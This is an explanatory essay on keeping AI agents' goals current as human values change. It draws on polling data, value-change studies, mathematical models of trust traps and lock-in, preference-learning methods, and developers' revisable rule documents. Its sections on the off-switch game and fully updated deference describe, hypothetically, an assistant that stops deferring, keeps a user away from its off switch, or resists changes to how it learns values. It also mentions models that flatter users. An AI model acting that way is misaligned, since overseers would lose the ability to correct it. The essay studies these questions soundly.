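In 1996, 27 per cent of American adults wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support reached 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and was 65 per cent in May 2026. An agent that still held the majority view of 1996 would have disagreed with most American adults by 2022.

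Most of the recent fall happened among Republicans. *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) traces the party figures back to 2004.

| Share in favour | 2004 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 87% | 87% |
| Independents | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 22% | 55% | 37% |

Republican support fell by 18 points in four years, far too fast for one generation to have replaced another. Some of the drop may come from people switching parties rather than changing their views. Either way, an assistant that learned each party's typical view in 2022 would now be wrong about Republicans but still right about Democrats.

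The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries similar questions since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries and found that countries had moved apart on 27 of 40 questions. When Australia and Pakistan first took part, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In their most recent surveys, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent. An agent whose view of how to bring up children had stayed fixed since those first surveys would now be out of date in both countries, in opposite directions.

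A society's values can change because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, which uses surveys from 80 countries between 1981 and 2014, argues that basic values normally change at the pace of generational replacement. Norms about gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality have recently changed much faster, because the pressure to conform used to slow these changes and now speeds them up. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* finds that younger people take part in religion less than older people, consider it less important and are less likely to belong to a religion. Participation declines first, then importance, then belonging, which is why many people still identify with a religion after they have stopped practising it.

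Some of this change has a predictable direction. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 moral issues across 94 societies. Norms tended to move towards whichever position people could better defend by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty. The paper's explanation is that such arguments persuade nearly everyone at least occasionally, while appeals to authority, loyalty or purity persuade only some people. The recent fall in American support for same-sex marriage goes against this trend. A designer therefore can't keep an agent up to date just by extending the trend, although a few years in one country don't refute a theory about global averages.

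### How much individuals change

Individuals change less than these figures might suggest. Psychologists often measure people's *basic values*, broad ideals such as security, achievement, pleasure and caring for others. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and compared how each person ranked nine such values at the start and at the end. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.70, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

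To see how much change that allows, suppose Ana's second and sixth most important values trade places, as do her third and fourth, and her seventh and eighth. The correlation between her old and new rankings is exactly 0.70. Her first and last values stay the same, but an assistant would need to know that security, for example, had dropped from second place to sixth.

Younger people changed more. The median was 0.51 for Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, and 0.72 for Baby Boomers. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German studies that followed people for 18 and 26 years, and found that values kept shifting until about age 40. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz’s Value Orientations* covers 25 groups of adults and reports small changes and moderate to high stability, even when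 people went through potentially life-changing events.

"Fairly stable" therefore reasonably describes basic values, at least after early adulthood, but not everything an assistant might learn about someone. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes values from short-term wants, practical goals and commitments tied to a person's identity. Ana may want pizza for an hour and keep a calorie limit for two years, while valuing both health and friendship throughout. When she stops counting calories, she may only have changed her mind about what those values require of her. An assistant that had learned why she set the limit would need less updating than one that had learned only the limit.

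### When an assistant holds people back

An out-of-date assistant is mostly a nuisance if Ana can see that it is wrong and correct it. It could do more harm if it also influenced what she values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this possibility mathematically.

The model keeps track of three things: the person's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values E that would serve the person best in their present surroundings. For Ana, imagine each as a position on a line that runs from caring only about calories to caring only about good company. As her health improves and she makes friends who like to cook, E moves slowly towards company. At each step, the other two change as follows:

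change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, α is how strongly it pulls Ana towards its picture of her, and w is how fast she adapts to her surroundings. The surroundings move at a steady speed v.

After a while, all three move at speed v with constant gaps between them. The assistant's picture can keep up that speed only if λ(V − M) = v, so it stays v/λ behind Ana. It therefore pulls her back by αv/λ at every step. To move forward at speed v in spite of this, she needs a forward pull of v + αv/λ from her surroundings. That pull is w times the distance between her and them, so

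Ana's lag = (v + αv/λ) / w = (α + λ)v / (λw)

Tomašev and colleagues' simulations use α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002 by default. The table shows the effect of changing α or λ.

| Assistant | α | λ | Ana's lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no pull | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| Learns faster | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 24 |
| Never updates | 0.1 | 0 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

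Ana would lag somewhat behind her surroundings even without the assistant, because adapting takes time. The default assistant doubles her lag, and faster learning removes most of the increase. If the assistant never updates, her lag keeps growing, because she eventually moves at only w/(α + w) of the speed of her surroundings, or one third with these numbers.

Ana would at least notice an assistant that never updated. In the model, the probability that people use their assistant is exp(−5d²), where d is the distance between V and M, so it falls as the assistant becomes less like them. Once Ana's values had moved one unit away from a fixed picture of them, she would use the assistant less than 1 per cent of the time. The default assistant is only 0.02 behind her, so she would use it 99.8 per cent of the time. It seems to understand her well, and nothing about it shows her that her values are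 lagging behind her life. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. A stronger pull doesn't make the trap easier to notice, because the distance between Ana and the assistant is v/λ whatever the value of α.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in the surroundings of 1,000 people with assistants. People took much longer to recover when their assistants had a strong pull and learned slowly. After one extreme change, people whose assistants had a weak pull recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using them.

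The effect could spread to whole societies, because laws and institutions partly follow what people value. Suppose institutions adjust to people's average values as quickly as people adjust to their surroundings. Under the default settings, but without any pull from assistants, society then changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Adding the pull reduces that fraction from half to a third.

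All of these results depend on the term α(M − V), which makes the assistant pull people towards their past. Tomašev and colleagues assumed this pull and did not measure it. They cite experiments in which AI influenced people, but those experiments don't establish that the influence is towards the past. In one, short conversations with an AI moved people away from their earlier views, reducing their belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average for at least two months. An assistant that suggests unfamiliar recipes might likewise help Ana to change sooner. On the other hand, language models often agree with their users too readily, which could make people more attached to their present views. The mathematical model helps to work out what would follow from a backward pull, but it isn't evidence that real assistants have one.

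Nor does anything in this assistant's objective reward holding Ana back, although an objective based on her initial preferences could.

### When people and a model learn from each other

Faster learning helps in that model, but it can cause another problem when people and an AI learn from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this might lead to *lock-in*, a state in which a set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change.

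Suppose Ana suspects that oat milk lowers blood pressure and mentions it to her assistant. The developer trains the next version on users' conversations, and when she asks that version, it tells her that oat milk probably does. She takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although it is partly based on what she said earlier. The following version learns from her increased confidence.

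In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical version, one AI model and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, each person takes a new measurement with some random error, combines all their measurements so far with the model's last estimate, and tells the model the result. The model combines everyone's reports and announces its own estimate. The people and the model each treat what they hear as independent evidence, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

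Let λ₁ be how much the model trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the model. (These have nothing to do with the learning rate λ above.) Trust of 1 means giving someone else's stated confidence full weight, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth. When the model announces an estimate, each of the N − 1 people takes in a share λ₂ of its confidence and repeats it, and the model then takes in a share λ₁ of what each of them repeats. The confidence that comes back is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ times what went out. The threshold is therefore

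(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below this threshold, each echo is weaker than the last, so new measurements dominate and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above it, the echoes grow, and errors in the earliest measurements gain weight faster than new evidence can correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is then certain to settle on a false value.

With 100 people and one model, N is 101. If trust is 0.1 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. There, estimates still approach the truth, but people become overconfident. If trust is 0.11 each way, the echo grows by a factor of 1.21 on each round trip and is almost seven times as strong after ten trips. If trust is 0.09 each way, the echo shrinks to about an eighth of its original strength over the same ten trips.

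Lock-in may be harder than this suggests for a model with a million users, which would seem to need hardly any trust. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows. If the model averaged its users' reports, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the threshold would become λ₂ = 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the model more than they trusted themselves. "False" here means only that the group doesn't end up at exactly the right number, and the theorem doesn't establish how far off it will be. The analysis also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than people.

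Even so, the result complicates the case for keeping agents up to date. Tomašev and colleagues' assistant does less harm when it learns faster from its user, but in Qiu and colleagues' model, giving users' reports more weight makes lock-in more likely. Users' beliefs can become stuck in that model even though the AI never stops learning from them. To avoid this, the AI would need to recognise which of their opinions had come from it.

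### Evidence from simulations and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model. Each simulated person started with an opinion taken from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In every round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, and updated their views. They believed the authority was an expert, but it had formed its opinion by reading theirs.

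In one run, simulated people gave opinions on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg would be remembered as having failed her own ideals by not retiring sooner. They began in two camps, averaging near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were around 0.9. Opinions on three other topics, including population decline, also converged near one end of the scale. Some simulated people switched sides, while others hedged their original claims.

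The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that might have changed their minds, so some convergence is unsurprising. The more interesting result is that opinions ended up near an extreme instead of in the middle, although this may be due to the tendencies of this particular language model.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same effect in a year of real conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and sorted them into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Its diversity score is 1 if randomly chosen pairs of concepts are completely unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

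This diversity fell over the year among people who used GPT-4 but rose among people who used GPT-3.5-turbo. Users may have given the two models different kinds of tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts. They suggest that people may sometimes learn to use a versatile model to explore more ideas, which would work against lock-in.

The evidence is stronger around the dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. If the new version has learned from recent users, the feedback loop should strengthen when it is introduced. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates the researchers could test, although other measures gave unclear results for one of them. A gradual change in who was using the site would be unlikely to cause such sudden turns, but something else that changed at the same time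 could have. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

A narrower range of concepts also differs from lock-in. Someone can write about fewer moral topics without changing their opinion on any of them, and people with opposite views on abortion mention many of the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. The chat logs are a good enough reason to run those experiments, but so far they provide little evidence that anyone's values have become locked in.

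### Should some commitments stay fixed?

Delay isn't always bad, because surroundings can change for the worse. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people do well if their values match their surroundings. If a society stopped respecting human rights, someone who went along with this would be well adapted under the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a stronger tie to past preferences might protect people in some catastrophic circumstances.

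In their equations, that protection is limited. An assistant that keeps learning delays a harmful change by some number of steps, then follows it at full speed. An assistant that never updates permanently slows harmful changes in the person, but it slows good ones too. It would be better to hold some commitments firmly and let others change. Ana's calorie limit should change when her life does, but a rule against serving nuts to her allergic partner shouldn't weaken because she has become more adventurous about food.

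The argument for fixing basic rights is stronger than the argument for fixing most other commitments. Rights protect people even when the majority turns against them, so an agent that gave up those rights as opinion shifted would remove the protection just when someone needed it. Gabriel suggests that basic rights should limit what a vote can decide, but this works only if the limits don't change with the votes. Fixed rules are also predictable, and nobody can use a debunking argument to talk an agent out of them.

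Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be. Goals based on a few deeply held commitments might therefore go out of date more slowly than goals based on a long list of preferences, although two years is too short to be sure.

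The difficulty is choosing what goes on the list. In 1996, some of the 73 per cent of Americans who did not support same-sex marriage would have called their view of marriage a basic commitment. An agent built to preserve that view would have resisted a change that most Americans later welcomed. An agent built to preserve the majority view of 2022 would now be resisting the decline in support for same-sex marriage. People who see marriage as a basic right will approve of only the second agent, while opponents of same-sex marriage may approve of only the first, and polls can't determine which group is right.

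A worldwide list would be even harder to write. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries had diverged most over personal freedom and obedience, and many rights concern one or the other. Even a rule against helping to end someone's life would be controversial, because the spread between countries' views on euthanasia grew by 61 per cent over the period they studied. If developers write the list, they may also make people more alike. Adding a fixed set of developers' values to Tomašev and colleagues' model drew every group towards the same point, even when people had little influence on one another.

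Fixing only abstract commitments would make agreement easier, but it might not keep an agent's behaviour steady. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region but brings jobs, which people could defend or oppose for the good of the community. An agent permanently committed to the good of the community could switch sides without giving up that commitment. A specific rule, such as a ban on building the factory, would prevent this but might become harmful if engineers found a way to eliminate the pollution.

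Fixed commitments therefore make the most sense when they rule out specific acts that would do severe or irreversible harm and that hardly anyone could later have a good reason to permit. Such commitments cover far less than most people's idea of basic rights. An agent that follows people's changing values also needs a stable rule about whose changes count. If the supermarket could quietly change that rule, the assistant might keep updating its goals every day without following Ana's values.

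## How can an agent's goals be updated as people change?

Even with a settled rule about whose changes count, an agent needs a way to find out that someone has changed and to act on it. It can follow the latest evidence of what people want, let people correct it, or try to predict how their values will change. Its developers can also revise its rules from time to time. Each method depends on a different assumption about how people change.

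### Following values as they drift

Suppose the assistant scores each of Ana's dinners from 0 to 10 for how much she seemed to care about company. A single score is unreliable, since she may have been tired or her friends may have been away. If the assistant assumes that her true level never changes, its best estimate is the average of all the scores. The hundredth score then counts for 1/100 of the average when it is added, and the thousandth for 1/1,000, so the longer the assistant has known her, the less a new dinner can shift its estimate.

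A *Kalman filter*, which engineers use to follow moving things such as aircraft, assumes that the true level drifts. It keeps an estimate and a *variance*, which measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. After each dinner it does three things:

1. It adds the *drift variance* to its own variance, because Ana may have changed since the last dinner.
2. It works out the weight of the new score, which is its variance divided by the sum of its variance and the *observation variance*. The observation variance measures how unreliable a single score is.
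3. It moves its estimate towards the new score by that weight and reduces its variance by the same proportion.

Suppose the drift variance is 1, the observation variance is 2, and the variance of the filter's estimate was 1 after the last dinner. Adding the drift raises the estimate's variance to 2, so the new score gets a weight of 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Updating on that score halves the variance back to 1, and the calculation repeats at the next dinner. The filter settles into this pattern whatever variance it starts with. From then on, the newest score counts for half of the estimate, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.

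Now imagine that Ana scores 0 at a hundred dinners, then starts inviting friends and scores 10 every time.

| New dinners | Estimate if values are fixed | Estimate with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 |

Because the filter adapts quickly, it also responds to noise and passing moods. If Ana scores 10 only once, on her birthday, the filter's estimate jumps to 5 and takes several ordinary dinners to come back down, while the plain average barely moves. The filter is also less accurate when Ana's true level stays the same. After a hundred such dinners, it would typically be off by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.14 for the plain average.

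A smaller drift variance makes the filter steadier. At 0.01, the weight of a new score settles at about 0.07. Someone has to choose this setting or estimate it from past behaviour. One setting won't suit everything an assistant learns, because Ana's cravings can change within the hour while her basic values may take decades. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in about a million records of real users' activity. In 77 per cent of them, the person kept returning to the same kind of thing. Interest faded in 13 per cent and grew in 8 per cent. About 1 per cent were brief spikes, which the paper recommends treating as one-off episodes unless later behaviour confirms them. An agent that expected every interest to drift quickly would therefore usually be wrong.

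People can also act against their values for a while, neither at random nor because their values have changed. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because a manager asked them to. A filter would treat several weeks of such behaviour as evidence that the employee now cared less about honesty.

### Teaching a model to forget

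Researchers have built the same idea into methods that learn rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the size of each update constant instead of shrinking it over time, which lets the learner follow a reward function that occasionally jumps. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a method related to the Kalman filter to learn from people's comparisons, with one setting for drift and another for mistaken choices.

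Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted the training of language models. Their method gives each comparison a weight of

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time at which someone made the comparison, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the latest comparison counts in full, one from 14 steps earlier counts for about half, and one from 50 steps earlier for about 8 per cent.

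The weighted method was tested on simulated changes in preferences. In one test, answers to survey questions moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The model then had to predict which of two answers people would prefer at the end. The weighted method was right more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary training and 50 per cent for guessing. The gap between the two methods reached about 20 percentage points in tests where many preferences changed suddenly near the end, because ordinary training mostly learned the old preferences. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well. Simply adding the date to each comparison made no meaningful difference.

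The method's mathematical guarantee holds whether preferences change gradually or all at once, but it requires a known limit on the total change. Forgetting also makes the guarantee improve more slowly as data is added. When preferences are fixed, the best comparable guarantees improve with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the possible error takes four times as much data. Here the guarantee improves only with the fourth root, so halving the possible error takes sixteen times as much data, even if the total change stays the same. Because the model stays fixed after training, it continues to reflect the preferences people had when the data ended.

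All these methods need evidence about the preference itself before they update. But a friend who hears that Ana has had a baby can suggest an earlier dinner without first watching her turn down ten late ones. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this kind of inference.

One study first measured how often events change people's preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants described experiences they had planned, such as a trip. For each experience, they rated six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

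The researchers then generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose among five replies, one of which would have suited her before. The best of 25 frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. All 25 picked the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence stating the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

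Models in the CUPID experiment seemed to rely on the latest conversations, which doesn't help when those conversations contain only the reason for a change. The scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversations. A language model also decided what each simulated user would come to prefer, and a real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. More than four in five real events changed little, so an assistant would often do better to ask the user than to assume a new preference after every event.

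### Letting people correct the agent

An agent that hasn't noticed a change in people's goals can still do the right thing if people are able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would have a reason to let people stop it. As in other assistance games, the agent aims to do what the person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is.

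Suppose the assistant is considering signing Ana up for a cooking course. This is worth +1 to her if she wants the course and −1 if she doesn't, and the assistant is 60 per cent sure that she does. It can sign her up without asking, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and give her the chance to switch it off before it acts.

| Assistant's choice | If Ana wants the course (60%) | If she doesn't (40%) | Average |
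|---|---|---|---|
| Sign her up without asking | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Announce the plan and defer to her | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring to Ana is best because she will use the switch only when the plan is bad for her. The assistant treats her reaching for the switch, unlike a power cut, as evidence that it has misjudged what she wants, so it needs no special rule about obedience.

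The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the assistant assigns a probability p of at least one half to Ana wanting the course, signing her up yields 2p − 1 on average and deferring yields p, so the gain from deferring is 1 − p. At 95 per cent confidence the gain is 0.05, and at complete certainty it is zero.

The calculation so far assumes that Ana never makes a mistake. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) adds a chance that the person errs. If Ana makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring yields p − e, which is better than acting only if e is less than 1 − p. The assistant therefore stops deferring to Ana once it thinks she is more likely to be wrong than it is. This is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't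 offer the child an off switch. But an assistant that overestimates its own knowledge would stop deferring to Ana when it shouldn't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfect, an agent will leave its switch working only if it has some uncertainty about what they want.

The game also assumes that the agent already aims at what the person wants, and building such an agent is most of the alignment problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this objection and proposes a way to alter any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates. The agent wouldn't have to believe that Ana knew better, but the original goal would still have to give it reasons to keep her well informed and to shut down without causing harm.

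### What happens once the agent has learned enough?

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay on the alignment theory website Arbital, argues that uncertainty about what people want can't make an agent defer to them for long. The agent could act on its current guess or let people switch it off, but it could also avoid being switched off, observe people until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned.

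Suppose the assistant would learn exactly what Ana wants by watching her for a month, and could then provide something worth 1 even if that wasn't a cooking course. Staying on would then yield 1 whatever she wants, while deferring would still yield 0.6. An assistant that foresees this has a reason to keep her away from the switch today, even before it has learned anything.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that if the assistant is right about this, Ana will be better off too, so switching it off would be a mistake. But the assistant may be wrong if the possibilities it started with don't include what she really wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that intends to cover the universe in paperclips of people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It could study people for centuries and get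 the colour right without considering that they might not want the paperclips.

As with Ana's cake, more evidence can make an agent with the wrong assumptions more confident in its mistake. The off-switch game's theorem is correct despite this objection, and an agent's uncertainty can protect people while it is learning. But the agent also needs a good account of what there is to learn.

Expected drift seems to solve this problem, because an agent that expects people to keep changing never finishes learning. In the dinner example, the filter's variance never falls below 1, however many dinners it has seen. The assistant also has a lasting reason to check with Ana, even if it knew for certain last week that she wanted the course. If there is a 10 per cent chance each week that she changes her mind, signing her up now yields 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while deferring yields 0.9.

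This answers only part of the objection. A 10 per cent chance of change supports deferring to someone who errs less than 10 per cent of the time, but tired people may err more often. The assistant may also be able to detect the change from Ana's messages to her friends, in which case her decision about the switch would add no information. More importantly, the assistant's rule for interpreting her changes stays fixed. If that rule treats anything she does late on a Thursday as a passing mood, the assistant will override her every Thursday and learn nothing from her protests. Ana would have to change the rule itself, but Arbital argues that an agent has the same reason to resist a change to its way of learning values as to resist a change to a fixed goal.

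Drift therefore gives an agent a reason to keep consulting people, but no reason to let them correct how it learns. The signalling-game paper leaves the repeated game, in which the person and the agent meet many times, for future work.

### Predicting where values are going

An agent that follows people's values or accepts their corrections changes its goals only after people change theirs. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that an AI that only follows people's current values will reinforce them, including any serious moral mistakes. They ask whether an AI could learn from history how values change and use this to anticipate the next change.

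They collected 38 gigabytes of books, legal texts, newspapers and other writing from the 13th to the 21st century and used it to train 18 language models, two for each century. Each model stands in for the people of its time. An AI agent moves through the nine centuries in order, puts questions to the model for each century, and learns from the answers. To compare the agent's values with those of any century, the researchers ask both models 5,104 questions, many of them about moral dilemmas, and condense each model's answers into 19 numbers. There are three tests:

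- **Follow** measures how close the agent's values are to those of the current century.
- **Predict** also measures how close they are to those of later centuries, which count for more.
- **Coevolve** lets the agent influence the stand-in for people, which trains on the agent's answers, and measures how close that stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

The simplest method retrains the agent on the latest century's preferences. The alternatives extend the past trend and train the agent on the predicted preferences. Suppose that 20, 30 and then 45 per cent of people favour something in three successive centuries. First-order extrapolation repeats the last rise of 15 points and predicts 60 per cent. Second-order extrapolation also includes the growth in the rise, from 10 points to 15, so it adds 20 points and predicts 65 per cent.

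Qiu and colleagues combined each method with learning from human feedback and with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the better result where they tried two variants. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Training | Latest values only | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
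| Follow | Human feedback | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Follow | Direct | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predict | Human feedback | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Predict | Direct | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | Human feedback | 38.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Coevolve | Direct | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

"Failed" means that training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions so badly that the researchers couldn't test it. Prediction helped in some rows and hurt in others, and a method that makes no predictions scored highest on the Predict test. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and they found that their historical models reflected real changes in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts are in English, and in the earlier centuries most people couldn't write.

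Recent American opinion on same-sex marriage shows how a prediction can go wrong. Extending the rise in support between 1996 and 2022 in a straight line gives 78 per cent for 2026. The real figure was 65 per cent, so an agent that had kept the 2022 figure of 71 would have been closer. Prediction relies on the forces behind past changes continuing, and it is hardest to know whether they will when values are about to change direction. ProgressGym also scores closeness to later values, whether or not those values are better.

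Later work has taken up parts of the project. Qiu later led the research on lock-in, which studies the two-way influence that the Coevolve test imitates. Cai and colleagues use ProgressGym's mathematical framework in their 2026 survey to describe how an AI could adapt to evolving values. Tomašev and colleagues model the same two-way influence with equations, and recommend this as a first step that needs few resources before simulating large numbers of agents. None of this work shows an agent correctly predicting how real people's values will change, and HorizonBench suggests that current models have trouble even with changes that have already happened.

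### Agents whose aims develop

The methods so far change what an agent believes about people's values, while its basic aim of serving those values stays fixed. An agent's own aims could also develop over its lifetime, as a person's do. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that there is a substantial chance that AI systems as capable as humans will have aims that develop this way. Besides choosing the right aims at the start, designers would then need a *meta-function*, a rule that guides the developing aims until they settle into a stable state in which the agent's behaviour fits human values.

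Spizzirri gives a reason to want something of this kind. Updating faster isn't enough, because revision has to be able to change the framework in which an agent understands values, as well as the values themselves. The assistant that scores Ana's dinners for company can keep adjusting as she wants more or less of it, but if she comes to care about how farms treat animals, no score for company will express that. A person who knew her would notice that she had started to talk about something new.

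Such a rule is harder to test than a fixed goal, since testers would have to judge the aims it eventually leads to as well as the agent's present behaviour. Designers also still have to choose the rule, and Spizzirri notes that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values, on which people disagree. If people never stop changing, an agent whose aims settle permanently will eventually fall behind them, unless its stable state includes a way to keep learning.

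*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes two ways to picture an agent that learns values. It can be seen as one agent that assigns probabilities to different values and revises them as evidence comes in, or as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to determine the values of the next. The second picture makes a problem easier to see, because each agent may have preferences about what its successor will value and may be able to influence the evidence.

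### Revising written rules

Some developers let people control how a model's goals are updated. They write a document describing how the model should behave, revise it over time, and train the model to follow it. This assumes that values change slowly enough for an organisation to keep up, and that the people revising the document will notice the changes that matter.

Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. The first version, from 2023, was mainly a list of principles. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a replacement that also explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why people want certain behaviour. During training, the model uses the constitution to criticise and revise its own answers.

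Giving a model the reason for a rule can also help when people's lives change, as with Ana's calorie limit, because the model can then consider whether the rule still applies. But an explanation leaves more to the model's judgement than a bare rule does, so outsiders have more trouble checking whether the model has followed it.

Anthropic intends to keep revising *Claude's Constitution*, which it describes as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be, and expects that parts of the document may come to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". *Claude's Constitution* says that many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback.

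Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution doesn't settle who is in charge of such changes or who has to approve them. He argues that it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. That is a good argument for keeping most of the text open. But if a company can easily correct a mistaken commitment, it can also easily drop one that has become expensive, so it matters who approves the changes.

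OpenAI has been more specific about its procedure. It published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and a major update in February 2025. Its announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, attributes the update partly to outside feedback. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that people from many parts of the company approve the final text. It also says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, received through comment forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input.

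Members of the public can influence the Model Spec, but OpenAI decides what to do with their suggestions. The people who send comments probably aren't typical of everyone the models affect. A survey of a representative group would be better evidence of what people want, although someone would still have to decide which majorities should count.

Many revisions have little to do with changes in human values. OpenAI says the usual causes include new capabilities, new products, and problems that its staff or the public have found. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false assumptions in a question, added a section on being clear about what a model can and can't do, and removed advice for older models that didn't reason before answering. Only the guidance about teenagers seems likely to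 reflect a shift in what the public thinks AI should do, and it could equally reflect a better understanding of the risks.

A document like this can also accommodate changes in people without being revised. The Model Spec has a few hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A model may change some defaults, such as its tone, in response to hints in the conversation. Others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only if someone explicitly asks, because OpenAI thinks they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". This sensibly leaves some changes to tracking and others to correction. Ana's assistant could learn from her behaviour that she likes shorter recipes, but wait for her to ask before it stopped warning her about salt.

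Revising the Model Spec doesn't immediately change the models. OpenAI usually describes behaviour that it hopes its models will reach within about three months, and training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. OpenAI therefore tests its models on scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. These tests can reveal where a model doesn't follow the current rules, but not whether those rules still match what people want.

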